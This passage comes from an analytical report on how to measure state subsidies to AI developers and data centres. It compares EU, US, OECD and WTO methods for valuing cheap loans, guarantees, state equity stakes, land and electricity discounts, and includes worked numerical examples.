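In the electric car case, the subsidy rate for loans was 0.16 per cent for BYD, 0.77 per cent for Geely and 0.98 per cent for SAIC, compared with total duties of 17.0, 18.8 and 35.3 per cent. The Commission counted other kinds of finance separately, including bank acceptance drafts, in which a bank promises to pay a supplier at a later date. The buyer gets several months to pay and, in the cases the Commission examined, paid no interest, so the Commission treated each draft as an interest-free short-term loan. At a short-term rate of 4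 per cent, a six-month draft for 1 billion yuan would be worth 20 million yuan to the buyer. A data centre operator could buy servers this way, and an analyst who looked only at bank loans and bonds would miss the subsidy.

The Commission also counted credit lines, which let a company borrow up to a limit whenever it wants. It used fees of 1.25 to 1.75 per cent as the benchmark. SAIC complained that these came from a small British bank's credit lines of up to £60,000, while its own lines ran to several billion euros. China's government said that fees of 0.25 to 1 per cent were more usual. The Commission kept its benchmark, which was close to those in its earlier cases. On a credit line of 10 billion yuan, a 1.5 per cent fee is 150 million yuan and a 0.5 per cent fee is 50 million, so an unsuitable benchmark can triple the estimate.

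### The OECD's below-market borrowing

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, can't demand documents when it estimates subsidies, so its method is the closest to what an outside analyst of AI companies could use. The OECD's *Measuring distortions in international markets* (2021) explains that most governments don't publish which firms get support or on what terms, so OECD researchers study the firms' accounts instead. This method also captures support that reaches firms through state banks.

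The benchmark interest rate for each firm combines a base rate for the currency in which it borrows, a credit spread, and an adjustment for implicit guarantees. The credit spread is the extra interest that lenders would want for a firm of that financial strength. Lenders may charge a state-owned firm less because they expect the government to rescue it, so the adjustment is meant to give the rate the firm would pay without that expectation. Below-market borrowing is the gap between the benchmark and the firm's actual average rate, multiplied by its debt.

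The OECD reports that below-market borrowing is large in heavy industry and fairly small in technology industries such as semiconductors, which raise more of their money by selling shares. The OECD doesn't yet count state purchases of shares on below-market terms, so it could find little state aid to a chip or AI company that the state supports mainly as an investor.

### The dispute over China's prime rate

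In June 2026 the OECD published new estimates showing that between 2005 and 2024 Chinese manufacturers received three to eight times as much support, relative to revenue, as firms based in OECD countries. Much of the gap came from below-market borrowing. Two critiques from China soon followed, both objecting to the base rate the OECD used. For most currencies the OECD uses an interbank rate, which banks charge one another. For China it uses the central bank's benchmark lending rate until the loan prime rate replaced it in 2019, and the loan prime rate after that.

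Zhu and Guo (2026), in *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China's Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated*, argue that the prime rate is closer to an average than to the lowest rate a good borrower can get. Both work at the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank, and Guo previously worked at the central bank. They cite central bank figures for March 2026, when 48.8 per cent of new loans had interest rates below the prime rate, 9.3 per cent were at it and 41.9 per cent were above it. They add that Chinese mortgage rates have also been below the five-year prime rate since 2023, mainly because of weak demand for housing, and that nobody would call this a huge subsidy to households.

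Li (2026), in *China Subsidy Estimates Depend on an Interest-Rate Yardstick*, tested how much the base rate matters. Li, who works at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, used companies listed on mainland Chinese stock exchanges from 2019 to 2024. Li changed only the base rate, keeping the firms, the debt figures and a simplified version of the formula the same. For the 147 largest firms in the sample, estimated below-market borrowing was 16.68 times as large with the prime rate as with a government bond rate, and 5.65 times as large as with SHIBOR, the Shanghai interbank rate. For 2024 alone, the multiples were 17.89 and 7.38. The prime rate gave the highest estimate in every industry covered.

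Li could not replicate the OECD's estimates because the OECD has not published its firm-level database, loan data, credit spreads, currency mix or full calculations. Li also warns that changing the base rate would not reduce the OECD's total by the same multiples, because the OECD's full method includes credit spreads and adjustments for guarantees.

The 10 billion yuan loan at 2.6 per cent shows why this caveat matters. Suppose the prime rate is 3.0 per cent and the government bond rate is 1.8 per cent. With no credit spread, the prime rate gives a subsidy of 40 million yuan a year and the bond rate gives none, so the ratio is infinite. Adding a credit spread of 2 points to both rates raises the subsidies to 240 million and 120 million yuan, and the ratio falls to two. When the base rate is close to the rate firms actually pay, a small change in it can multiply the estimated subsidy many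 times over. The effect on a full estimate is smaller, though a factor of two would still matter.

The OECD reasons that state banks and policy banks issue most corporate loans in China, at rates close to the benchmark, and that state-owned firms can borrow at rates that don't fully reflect their credit risk. This is a reason to expect cheap loans, but it also means the March 2026 figures can't settle the matter. If state banks lend cheaply to many favoured firms, policy could be the reason half of new loans cost less than the prime rate. Still, the OECD's argument doesn't show that the prime rate is the right starting point, and the critics are right that the prime rate is a poor measure of the cheapest commercial credit when half of new loans cost less.

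An analyst can also count the same credit risk twice by adding the whole spread between government bonds and the firm's debt to the prime rate. The prime rate already includes a premium for lending to a company instead of the government, so the benchmark would be too high. An analyst should add the whole spread only when starting from a government bond rate, and otherwise add just the difference in borrowing costs between a very safe company and the firm, as the European Commission does with AA and B bonds.

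Zhu and Guo go too far in the other direction. The OECD estimates subsidies to the Chinese firms in its sample at 2.4 per cent of revenue, of which 1.6 points come from cheap loans. They say that without these loans Chinese firms would have received no more than manufacturers elsewhere. But if the base rate is wrong, the estimate for loans should be smaller, and they don't show that it should be zero.

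### Guarantees

A state can also make borrowing cheaper by promising to repay a lender if the firm fails. Under the American rules, the benefit is the difference between the total cost of the guaranteed loan and the total cost of a comparable loan without the guarantee, including fees:

subsidy amount = (rate without guarantee − rate with guarantee) × outstanding principal − guarantee fee

If a data centre operator would pay 7 per cent interest on a 10 billion yuan loan without a state guarantee, but pays 4.5 per cent with one and gives the state a fee of 50 million yuan a year, the subsidy amount is 200 million yuan a year. Gross state funding is zero unless the operator defaults, because the state has lent nothing. The operator still buys chips with the private lender's 10 billion yuan, and a count of computing power has to include those chips.

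When a government guarantees a loan to a company it owns, Commerce finds no benefit if the company shows that private shareholders in the same country normally give such guarantees on similar terms. This exception could matter for data centre companies owned by Chinese cities.

Guarantees can also make credit ratings misleading. In one European case that Mueller describes, Moody's had given an exporter a top rating, but the rating applied to debt that a local bank had guaranteed, so it didn't show what the exporter would have paid to borrow without the guarantee.

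### Launch aid for Airbus

Some state loans have to be repaid only if a project succeeds. The best-known example is the launch aid that France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom gave Airbus to develop new aircraft. The governments paid part of the development costs, and Airbus repaid them with a charge on each aircraft it delivered. If a model sold badly, the governments might never get all their money back.

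The United States challenged this aid at the WTO in 2004. To find the benchmark, both sides had to add the governments' own borrowing rate, a premium for lending to a company like Airbus, and a project premium for the risk that a particular aircraft would fail. Their economists disagreed most about the project premium, since few private lenders finance anything similar. The Appellate Body found in 2011 that Airbus had received a benefit, although it criticised how the panel had handled the project premium. In 2019 a WTO arbitrator allowed the United States to retaliate against up to about 7.5 billion dollars of European trade a year.

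The project premium can greatly affect the size of the subsidy. Suppose a project has a 40 per cent chance of failing, and the lender gets nothing if it fails. A lender who would accept 4 per cent a year on a safe five-year loan would need about 15 per cent on this one. A government loan at 6 per cent may seem to carry a normal rate, but the subsidy is worth roughly 90 million euros a year for each billion lent.

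A loan to train a large AI model could work in the same way if the developer had to repay it only out of the model's revenue. An outsider would have to estimate the chance of commercial failure, and developers and their investors disagree about that too. The American rules cover the related case of interest-free loans that a company repays only after some future event. Commerce treats the balance as an ordinary interest-free loan while repayment remains a realistic possibility. If the event is no longer realistic, or if it happens and the government makes no serious attempt to collect, Commerce counts the whole balance as a grant, which raises the subsidy amount from a year's interest to the full sum outstanding.

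### Lending to AI firms and data centres

Public information about state lending to AI mostly consists of announced totals. Bank of China, one of the country's largest state-owned banks, said in January 2025 that it would provide at least 1 trillion yuan of finance to the AI industry over five years, including at least 300 billion through shares and bonds. It published neither the interest rates nor a list of borrowers. If the other 700 billion were all loans, outstanding at the same time and on the terms in the earlier table, the subsidy would be between 4.2 billion and 30.8 billion yuan a year. The 700 billion is itself an uncertain measure of gross state funding, since "finance" may include credit lines that companies never use and new loans that replace old ones.

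China's central bank also runs a programme that lends at low rates to banks that have made loans to technology firms or for new equipment. It raised the programme's limit from 500 billion to 800 billion yuan in May 2025, and to 1.2 trillion in January 2026. The programme covers much more than AI, and the low rate helps a developer only if the commercial bank passes it on. The finance ministry also pays part of the interest on some equipment loans. An analyst should subtract these payments from the contract rate to find what the firm pays, and check that the firm hasn't also reported them as grants.

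Zhu and Guo's data suggest that loans have mattered less for technology companies than for builders and utilities. Listed firms that they class as research-intensive, profitable and light on physical assets raised 2 trillion yuan from share sales and 640 billion in new debt from 2019 to 2025. Construction, utilities and transport accounted for about half of all new debt at listed companies from 2018 to 2025. But the sample covers only companies listed on mainland exchanges, so it excludes Alibaba, Tencent and unlisted AI developers. Data centre operators also need far more buildings and equipment than a typical software company. An analyst looking for state loans would therefore do better to start with the companies that build and power data centres than with the developers that rent them.

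In November 2025 the US Department of Energy lent Constellation, a power company, 1 billion dollars to restart a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island. Microsoft has agreed to buy the reactor's electricity to match its data centres' electricity use, but the loan doesn't appear in Microsoft's accounts. The same month, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could make it cheaper to finance AI chips. After a public outcry, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not want government guarantees for its data centres. If such a guarantee had cut the interest rate on 100 billion dollars of debt by 2 percentage points, it would have been worth 2 billion dollars a year before fees.

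Private lending to American data centres also provides a benchmark that is hard to find in China. In October 2025 investors agreed to lend about 27 billion dollars for Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana at roughly 6.6 per cent, a little over 2 percentage points more than the US government paid to borrow. An analyst could add the same margin to a Chinese government bond rate of 1.8 per cent to get a benchmark of about 4 per cent for a similar project in China. Meta had promised to cover part of the investors' possible losses, so the benchmark for a weaker operator would need a larger margin.

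South Korea launched a 150 trillion won fund for strategic industries, including AI and chips, in December 2025, and part of the money is for low-interest loans. Japan changed its law in 2025 so that a state agency could guarantee bank loans to makers of advanced chips, with the start-up Rapidus in mind. A total of gross state funding should include the Korean loans in full once companies draw them. The Japanese guarantees would add nothing to the total unless a borrower defaulted, although the bank loans they cover would still pay for factories.

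## State equity and venture funds

Young technology firms borrow little and sell shares instead, because they have few assets for a bank to seize and often no profits to pay interest with. In Zhu and Guo's sample of listed Chinese companies, research-intensive, profitable firms with few fixed assets got 75 per cent of their outside finance from selling shares between 2019 and 2025. The figure was 60 per cent for similar firms with more plant and equipment, and between 41 and 47 per cent for traditional firms.

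Zhu and Guo take this as evidence that subsidies matter little, because shareholders bear risk and expect a return. But that depends on who the shareholders are. State-owned capital made up 82 per cent of new investor contributions to Chinese venture funds in 2024, according to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. The figure doesn't carry over to Zhu and Guo's sample of listed companies, which also sell shares to the public, but young AI developers rely heavily on venture money. The OECD's subsidy database doesn't yet include state share purchases, though the OECD is working on adding them.

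### The private-investor test

When a state buys shares in a company, it provides a subsidy only if private investors wouldn't have made the same deal. Under Article 14(a) of the WTO's SCM Agreement, the decision must be "inconsistent with the usual investment practice" of private investors in that country. The article mentions risk capital, so a state fund may back a company that will probably fail, as long as private investors there make similar bets. The agreement doesn't define usual practice. Treaty text published by the USTR, the American trade office, gives a little more detail, stating that private investors expect a company to seek a return and that they pay market value for publicly traded shares.

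The US Commerce Department applies the test in steps, under eCFR's *§ 351.507 Equity*. It first looks for private investors who bought a significant number of new shares at about the same time. If the state paid more than they did, the difference is the benefit:

subsidy amount = (price the state paid − price private investors paid) × shares bought

Suppose a city fund pays 50 yuan each for 20 million new shares while private buyers pay 40. The city spends 1 billion yuan, of which 200 million is a subsidy. If the city also pays 40, the subsidy is zero, but the company still has 800 million yuan of state money to spend on AI chips. Commerce adjusts the comparison if the shares carry different rights, such as a first claim on the proceeds when someone buys the company.

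If there is no usable private price, Commerce asks whether the firm was "equityworthy", meaning that a reasonable private investor at the time of the investment would have expected a reasonable return within a reasonable period. Commerce looks at forecasts made before the investment, the firm's accounts, its returns over the previous three years, and whether private investors had bought shares. It also asks for the analysis on which the government based its decision, and normally finds a benefit if there wasn't one. If the firm fails the test, Commerce treats the whole investment as the benefit, as if it were a grant.

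Most young AI developers lose money for years, so their past returns would count against them and the assessment would depend heavily on forecasts. Suppose a state fund pays 100 million yuan for shares that have a 10 per cent chance of being worth 2 billion in seven years and will otherwise be worth nothing. Their expected value in seven years is 200 million. If venture investors want an expected return of 20 per cent a year, the shares are worth 200 ÷ 1.2^7 = 56 million today, and the subsidy is 44 million. If the chance of success is 20 per cent, the shares are worth 112 million and there is no subsidy. If Commerce decides that the firm was unequityworthy, the subsidy is the full 100 million. An outsider probably could not tell whether the chance of success was 10 or 20 per cent.

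*Far From Normal*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, raises a further difficulty. It argues that analysts can identify below-market equity only afterwards, from poor returns, whereas the SCM Agreement considers the original investment. A poor return on a single venture investment proves little, since most such investments fail. Persistently poor returns across a large state portfolio would be better evidence, but they wouldn't show which companies got the subsidy.

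### The Hynix rescue

Market prices are hardest to find when a company is close to collapse. Hynix was in that position in 2001, when its creditors agreed to the rescue that led to the Korean memory chip disputes. The rescue was worth 7 billion dollars, including a 2 billion dollar swap of debt for shares, according to Prusa (2008). A second rescue followed in December 2002. The United States, the European Communities (now the EU) and Japan attributed Hynix's rescue to the Korean government and imposed countervailing duties. The American duty was 44 per cent, and IndustryWeek reported that it survived the 2005 appeal.

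In a debt-for-equity swap, a creditor cancels a debt and gets new shares in return. When Hynix's creditors did this, Japan counted the cancelled debt at face value and the shares at zero, which made the swap equivalent to a grant. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 2007 that this overstated the benefit, because Japan hadn't properly explained why the shares were worth nothing from Hynix's point of view. A WTO panel had already faulted the European Communities for applying a grant formula to every Hynix measure it treated as a subsidy.

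Crowley and Palmeter (2009), in *Japan*, suggest a better calculation. A failing company's debt is worth far less than its face value because few people expect the company to repay it. An investigator who assumes the shares are worthless should therefore also value the debt at its distressed price. Suppose creditors cancel 1 billion dollars of debt, which would sell for 300 million, in exchange for shares. Japan's method gives a benefit of 1 billion, and Crowley and Palmeter's gives 300 million. If the shares are worth 100 million, the benefit under their method falls to 200 million.

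Korea also argued that existing creditors can rationally accept terms that a newcomer would refuse. Suppose a company owes a bank 1 billion dollars, and the bank would recover 200 million if the company closed. If the bank lends another 100 million, it has an even chance of recovering 700 million in total, and otherwise gets nothing. Its expected recovery is 350 million, or 250 million after subtracting the new loan, which is 50 million more than it would recover by closing the company. An outsider whose loan ranked behind the bank's would get nothing back even if the rescue worked.

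The Appellate Body refused to set separate standards for insiders and outsiders, writing, "There is but one standard—the market standard". The investigator must ask what rational investors of either kind would have offered. Crowley and Palmeter agree in the case of Hynix. In their example, spending 10 dollars gives a distressed firm an even chance of being saved, and the firm will be worth 100 dollars if it is saved and nothing if it is not. The firm is therefore worth 40 dollars, and an outsider who buys a quarter of it for 10 dollars pays a fair price, so owner and outsider reach the same decision. But the example leaves out old debt, which is the reason the bank and the newcomer disagree.

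Crowley and Palmeter accept that insiders might rationally pay more if they know something outsiders can't find out, such as how good an unreleased chip is. They doubt Korea could have proved this, because Micron, an American rival that knew the industry well, had offered $3.4 billion for Hynix in early 2002.

The US Commerce Department still normally asks whether a new private investor would buy the shares, rather than whether an existing investor would put in more money. This could matter for AI developers, whose early backers sometimes fund another round to protect their earlier investment. Commerce could find a subsidy even if a state fund that owns a tenth of a struggling developer acted just as a private shareholder would.

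An investigator also has to spread a one-off benefit over several years. Japan spread the benefit of the 2001 rescue over 2001 to 2005, and lost at the WTO for still collecting the duty in 2006. Commerce spreads equity benefits over at least 12 years. Ignoring interest, a benefit of 1 billion yuan comes to 200 million a year over five years, or about 83 million a year over twelve. Crowley and Palmeter would match the period to the life of the assets the money buys, which for AI chips would be closer to Japan's five years.

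### Chinese guidance funds

Government guidance funds are investment funds that Chinese central and local governments set up to steer money towards priority industries. Wang puts their committed capital at 7.7 trillion yuan at the end of 2024, or 6.44 trillion without infrastructure partnerships. Both are promises, and the funds may have paid in much less. Nearly a quarter of the money from 2000 to 2023 went to AI-related firms. The main national funds are:

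| Fund | Launched | Size (yuan) | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip fund ("Big Fund"), phase 1 | 2014 | 138.7 billion | Chipmakers and their suppliers |
| Chip fund, phase 2 | 2019 | 204 billion | Chipmakers and their suppliers |
| Chip fund, phase 3 | 2024 | 344 billion | AI chips and chipmaking equipment |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | January 2025 | 60 billion | Early-stage AI firms |
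| National venture capital guidance fund | December 2025 | 100 billion | AI, chips, quantum technology, biopharma |

These funds add up to 847 billion yuan, but most of that is for chip factories and equipment, and AI developers and data centres may receive none of it. The 100 billion yuan fund invests in three regional funds with registered capital of 30 to 47 billion yuan each, and these invest in smaller funds, which private managers typically run. Adding up all three layers would count some of the money three times.

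Cheng and Lim (2025) found in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* that state investors usually hold minority stakes in Chinese AI firms and use board seats and preferred shares for influence. Minority stakes make the private-investor test easier to apply, because there are often private buyers to compare with. Unitree, a robot maker in Hangzhou, raised nearly 1 billion yuan from two state-backed investors and private ones including Meituan, a delivery company. If they all paid the same price for the same kind of share, the subsidy is zero. Prices in private rounds are often secret at the time, but companies that list in Hong Kong generally have to disclose in their prospectus what early investors paid.

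A critic could reply that the private price itself depends on the state. Rhodium Group argues that guidance funds signal to private investors where to put their money. Suppose private buyers pay 40 yuan a share only because they expect a state-backed company to get help in a crisis, and would otherwise pay 25. Measured against 25 yuan, the subsidy on 20 million shares is 300 million yuan instead of zero. The same problem arises with steel, so an investigator would have to explain how state money raised the price.

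The European Commission treated guidance fund investments as a subsidy in its July 2024 provisional findings on Chinese electric cars. According to Rhodium Group, the Commission argued that the deals served industrial aims and didn't reflect the real risks. The argument about risk is stronger because, in the Hynix case, the Appellate Body accepted that a government could order a creditor to lend on commercial terms, which would give the borrower no benefit.

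Some of these investments are closer to loans. More than 80 per cent of Chinese venture and private equity deals contain a redemption clause, which obliges the company to buy back the investor's shares with interest if it misses a target, such as listing on a stock exchange by a set date. In about two-thirds of cases, the founder is also personally liable. Suppose a state fund invests 500 million yuan with a buyback at 6 per cent interest, and an unsecured lender would charge 12 per cent. Treated as a loan, the investment carries a subsidy of 30 million yuan a year. This estimate is probably too high, since the fund also profits if the company does well. Local officials often also require the company to reinvest in their area, which adds costs and further reduces the benefit.

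A state shareholding is also a reason to check for other forms of state support. The OECD found that companies more than 25 per cent government-owned tended to get more grants and cheap loans relative to their revenue.

### American stakes in chipmakers

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for 8.9 billion dollars, buying 433.3 million new shares at 20.47 dollars each. The money came from grants that Intel had already won, according to court documents cited in *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026).

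The 8.9 billion dollars would have been a subsidy in full if it had been paid as grants, but under Commerce's own rule the share purchase gives Intel no benefit. Four days before the deal, the Japanese investor SoftBank had agreed to pay 23 dollars a share for 2 billion dollars of new Intel stock, and the government paid about 1.1 billion dollars less than it would have at that price. The share purchase used the same money as the grants, so gross state funding is 8.9 billion dollars either way, and an analyst who has already counted the grants shouldn't add the purchase.

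Intel may have had little choice about the government's 10% stake. A shareholder, Richard Paisner, is suing Intel's board and the Commerce Department over the deal, and TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026) describes filings which suggest that officials weren't willing to bargain. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026. The Appellate Body uses the terms of an "unconstrained exchange" for comparison, so a price agreed under pressure would be a poor benchmark for other deals.

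The government has since made similar deals with smaller companies. In December 2025 it moved to take a 150 million dollar stake in xLight, a laser start-up. In July 2026 it signed letters of intent to give seven chip companies a combined 874 million dollars in return for minority stakes, according to *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies* (Nazzaro, 2026). GlobalFoundries is to get up to 300 million, Kepler up to 245 million and Multibeam up to 140 million, and the rest is to go to equipment makers. Until the share prices are known, the subsidy could be anywhere from zero to the full 874 million.

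### Gulf funds

In October 2024, Abu Dhabi's MGX joined a $6.6 billion funding round for OpenAI that valued the company at $157 billion. Qatar's sovereign fund joined Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025. In February 2026, MGX was one of the lead investors in a $30 billion round for Anthropic at a valuation of $380 billion.

If these funds paid the same price as private investors in the same rounds, the subsidy is zero, even though the developers can spend all of the money on computing power. The announcements gave the total size of each round but not each investor's share, so outsiders can only set an upper limit on the Gulf governments' contribution.

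A developer receives no money when a state fund buys its shares from an existing shareholder. In March 2024 a company linked to Mubadala, another Abu Dhabi state fund, agreed to buy about $500 million of Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. That money went to FTX's estate to repay its creditors, so it doesn't belong in a total of state money available for Anthropic's chips.

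## Land, electricity and tax relief for data centres

A state can also help a data centre by selling the operator land or electricity below the market price, or by exempting it from a tax that other firms pay. Investigators value all three by multiplying a gap in prices or tax rates by a quantity, such as square metres or kilowatt-hours, so most of the argument is again about which benchmark to use.

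### Land at Taiwanese and Thai prices

Companies can't own land in China, so one that wants to build buys a land-use right, which for industrial plots normally lasts 50 years and is renewable for another 50. Lexaris, a legal database, reproduces the provisional regulation in the EU's electric car case, which explains the calculation. The European Commission takes the contract price, subtracts anything the local government refunded, and compares the result with a foreign benchmark. It normally spreads the gap over the life of the right:

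subsidy amount per year = area × (benchmark price − price paid + refund) ÷ 50

Suppose a data centre operator buys 100,000 square metres of land at 600 yuan per square metre, the city refunds 100 yuan per square metre, and the benchmark price is 1,500 yuan. The operator has paid 100 million yuan less than the benchmark, or 2 million a year over 50 years. An analyst who missed the refund would calculate 90 million.

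The European Commission rejected Chinese land prices because local authorities set them with an official valuation system that takes industrial policy into account. In its final regulation, the Commission found that BYD, Geely, SAIC and Tesla had obtained their land for free, at the auction's starting price, for the deposit required to bid, or under a special agreement with a city. China's government replied that bidding reflected supply and demand.

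An outsider can look for the same signs, since Chinese authorities publish land sale results online. A sale at the starting price is weak evidence on its own, though, because any auction with only one interested buyer ends at that price, and few companies want ten hectares on the edge of a small city in Inner Mongolia.

The European Commission used average industrial land prices in Taiwan as its benchmark. It took the actual price for each year from 2013 onward and valued earlier purchases by adjusting the 2013 price for inflation and economic growth. China's government objected that some of the car plants were far from the rich coast, in places such as Xi'an and Hunan. The Commission answered that most of the sampled companies' sites were in developed eastern provinces, and that Shanghai has over 3,900 people per square kilometre, almost six times Taiwan's density.

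Taiwanese land prices wouldn't work as a benchmark for many AI data centres in China. The regional hubs in China's national plan include Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia, and Inner Mongolia has about 20 people per square kilometre. Using Taiwanese prices there would produce a large measured subsidy mainly because Taiwan is crowded.

The benchmark also compares two different things, because a Taiwanese buyer owns the land for ever and a Chinese buyer gets 50 years. The Commission said it could find no suitable adjustment for this, but a rough one exists. If land earns a constant rent, 50 years of that rent are worth this share of the full ownership price, where r is the yearly discount rate:

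share = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + r)^50

The share is 91 per cent at a discount rate of 5 per cent and 77 per cent at 3 per cent. In the example, the total gap would fall from 100 million yuan to about 87 million or 66 million respectively. The chance of renewal would offset part of this reduction.

American investigators use Thai land prices as a benchmark. In its wood mouldings case, the US Department of Commerce reasoned that no Chinese land price was usable, and that world prices weren't either, because land can't be imported. It used 2010 prices for Thai industrial land, adjusted for inflation, on the grounds that Thailand had similar income levels and population density to China and that manufacturers saw it as an alternative location. The Chinese exporter offered newer figures, including Malaysian land prices for 2014 to 2019 and a worldwide survey of warehouse rents. Commerce rejected the Malaysian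 prices because the exporter had shown only that national incomes were comparable, and the survey because it covered places such as Munich and Stockholm.

SAIC had asked the European Commission to use land prices from Thailand or Malaysia, pointing out that American investigators had used both. The Commission refused, partly because SAIC's Thai figures covered only 2010, while the carmakers had bought their land in many different years. American investigators have relied on the 2010 Thai prices for years.

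The two authorities also spread the benefit differently. Commerce uses the average life of an industry's equipment, eight years for wood mouldings, and adds interest. For a total gap y, a period of n years and a discount rate d, the formula in its rules is

benefit in year k = [y/n + (y − (k − 1) × y/n) × d] ÷ (1 + d)

With a gap of 100 million yuan and a rate of 5 per cent, the benefit is 16.7 million yuan in the first year and falls to 12.5 million in the eighth. The European method gives 2 million a year before interest. Both methods produce small duties. Land added 1.20 percentage points to BYD's duty rate, 0.82 to Geely's, 0.65 to SAIC's and 0.05 to Tesla's. In the American case, the land benefit equalled 1.17 per cent of sales.

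Copying two US practices would give a misleading estimate of a developer's real gain. First, the US Department of Commerce treated a plot as subsidised although the wood company had bought it from a private individual, who had bought it at a public court auction and resold it at a profit. Commerce argued that the state's control of land distorts resale prices too. That may be true, but no state body took part in the resale. Second, Commerce ignores purchases above the benchmark. If a company buys one plot for 100 million yuan less than the benchmark and another for 80 million more, Commerce counts 100 million, although the company's net gain is only 20 million.

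### Industrial parks and substations

Chinese data centres often stand in industrial parks. In the woven sacks investigation that became part of DS379, the US Commerce Department treated cheap land in such a park as specific because only firms in the park could have it. The WTO panel agreed that support limited to one region can be specific even if every firm there is eligible, but it ruled that the location of the plot was not enough. The same local authority controlled the land inside and outside the park, and Commerce had not shown that it offered different terms inside. A data centre in a county's park therefore probably has a specific subsidy if the county charges 200 yuan a square metre for plots in the park and 500 across the road, but it has none if the price is 500 everywhere.

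Sale documents can settle the matter more directly. The European Commission found that one SAIC land sale required bidders to belong to the car industry. A notice that reserved a plot for data centres would be equally strong evidence, and an outsider could find it without a questionnaire.

Parks also come with roads, water and power lines. Subsidy rules exempt general infrastructure, which the panel in the Airbus dispute defined as infrastructure available to all or nearly all users. A high-voltage line that feeds a whole province is therefore exempt, but a substation that a city builds for a single data centre campus probably isn't.

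As with loans, the subsidy is what the firm gains, whatever the state spends. Suppose a city spends 300 million yuan on a substation, and a commercial supplier would charge 20 million a year for the same connection. If the data centre operator pays 5 million a year, the subsidy is 15 million a year. The exemption for general infrastructure doesn't cover the electricity that flows through the substation, which the state sells like any other good.

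### Comparing electricity tariffs

Investigators value electricity as they value steel, multiplying the kilowatt-hours used by the difference between the benchmark tariff and the tariff paid. A large customer usually pays a charge for each kilowatt-hour and a monthly fee for capacity. In the wood mouldings case, the US Department of Commerce had to redo part of its calculation because the company had mislabelled its capacity fee, which led Commerce to compare it with the wrong item in the tariff list.

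The capacity fee matters more in price comparisons for data centres because they run day and night and so spread it over more electricity. Suppose the fee is 30 yuan a month for each kilowatt of peak demand. A data centre that always draws its peak load pays 0.04 yuan per kilowatt-hour in capacity fees, and a factory with the same peak demand that uses a third as much electricity pays 0.12. The data centre's average price is 0.08 yuan lower although both pay the same tariff. An analyst who compared average prices would report a nonexistent subsidy of about 72 million yuan a year for a data centre that draws a constant 100 megawatts.

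An electricity tariff that every customer can get is not specific, however low it is. *Regulation (EU) 2016/1037 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) rules out specificity when a scheme has objective criteria, eligibility is automatic, and officials stick to the criteria. A discount for anyone who draws more than 50 megawatts could meet that test, unless the record of who used it suggested that it was specific in practice.

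American investigators got around the problem by comparing provinces. *Changzhou Trina Solar Energy Co. v. United States* (Restani, 2020), a US Court of International Trade ruling on Chinese solar cells, describes how they arrived at this method. China hadn't fully explained how officials set electricity tariffs, so Commerce drew an adverse inference, filling the gap with an assumption unfavourable to the party that withheld the information, and concluded that cheap power was specific. The court sent the finding back in 2018 because Commerce hadn't explained which facts it was assuming or how they led to its conclusion.

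Commerce next found that the cheap power went to a limited group of industries, and the court sent that finding back in 2019 for more explanation. On its third attempt, Commerce argued that the support was regional because electricity tariffs differed between provinces, China's central planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, helped set them, and China hadn't shown that costs explained the differences. The court accepted this in August 2020.

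Canadian Solar, one of the companies in the case, objected that Commerce hadn't named any subsidised region. It added that many solar producers were in the provinces with the highest electricity tariffs, and that Commerce had used those tariffs as its benchmark. Restani held that China's silence had made a more precise finding impossible, and that under American law a central government's support for a region counts as specific no matter who in the region uses it.

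Using the highest provincial tariffs as the benchmark may be fair as a penalty for withholding information, but it is a poor way to measure a subsidy. A province with large dams, or with coal mines next to its power stations, has cheap electricity for ordinary reasons, and this benchmark makes almost every customer outside the most expensive provinces look subsidised. The same would happen in the United States, where industrial customers pay roughly 6 cents a kilowatt-hour in Texas and 20 cents in California. A Texan data centre drawing 100 megawatts would seem to receive a subsidy of 123 million dollars a year. The finding of specificity would fail because no federal body sets both prices, but the calculated subsidy would be just as misleading.

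Findings about Chinese electricity tariffs also go out of date quickly. Power accounted for 0.83 per cent of sales in the wood mouldings case, which covered 2019. In October 2021 China's planning agency abolished the official tariff lists for industrial and commercial customers and told them to buy at market-based prices. An analyst in 2026 would need evidence of what a particular data centre pays now.

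Heavy electricity use doesn't prove that a subsidy is specific to an industry. The US Commerce Department found that cheap South Korean electricity favoured steelmakers, based on how much power steel and a few other industries consumed. In December 2024 the Court of International Trade sent the finding back for a better explanation. Data centres also use a lot of power, so an investigator would have to show that they benefit more than expected given their consumption.

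### Half-price power for Chinese chips

In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese AI chips. Data centres with foreign chips, such as Nvidia's, didn't qualify.

This discount is much easier to investigate than an ordinary provincial tariff. It depends on using domestic goods, and the SCM Agreement automatically treats such prohibited subsidies as specific. The benchmark is also easy to find, since it is the price that a similar data centre with foreign chips pays in the same province. The investigator therefore doesn't have to settle whether Guizhou's hydropower makes its tariffs too low.

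The size of an electricity subsidy depends on how much electricity the data centre uses. A data centre drawing 100 megawatts on average uses 876 gigawatt-hours a year, so a discount of 0.2 yuan per kilowatt-hour is worth about 175 million yuan a year. Suppose 80 of the 100 megawatts reach the servers and the rest goes to cooling and losses. If each chip needs 1.6 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, the site holds 50,000 chips. At an assumed price of 150,000 yuan each, the chips cost 7.5 billion yuan.

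| Discount per kilowatt-hour | Subsidy amount per year | Share of the chips' purchase price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 yuan | 88 million yuan | 1.2% |
| 0.2 yuan | 175 million yuan | 2.3% |
| 0.3 yuan | 263 million yuan | 3.5% |
| 0.4 yuan | 350 million yuan | 4.7% |

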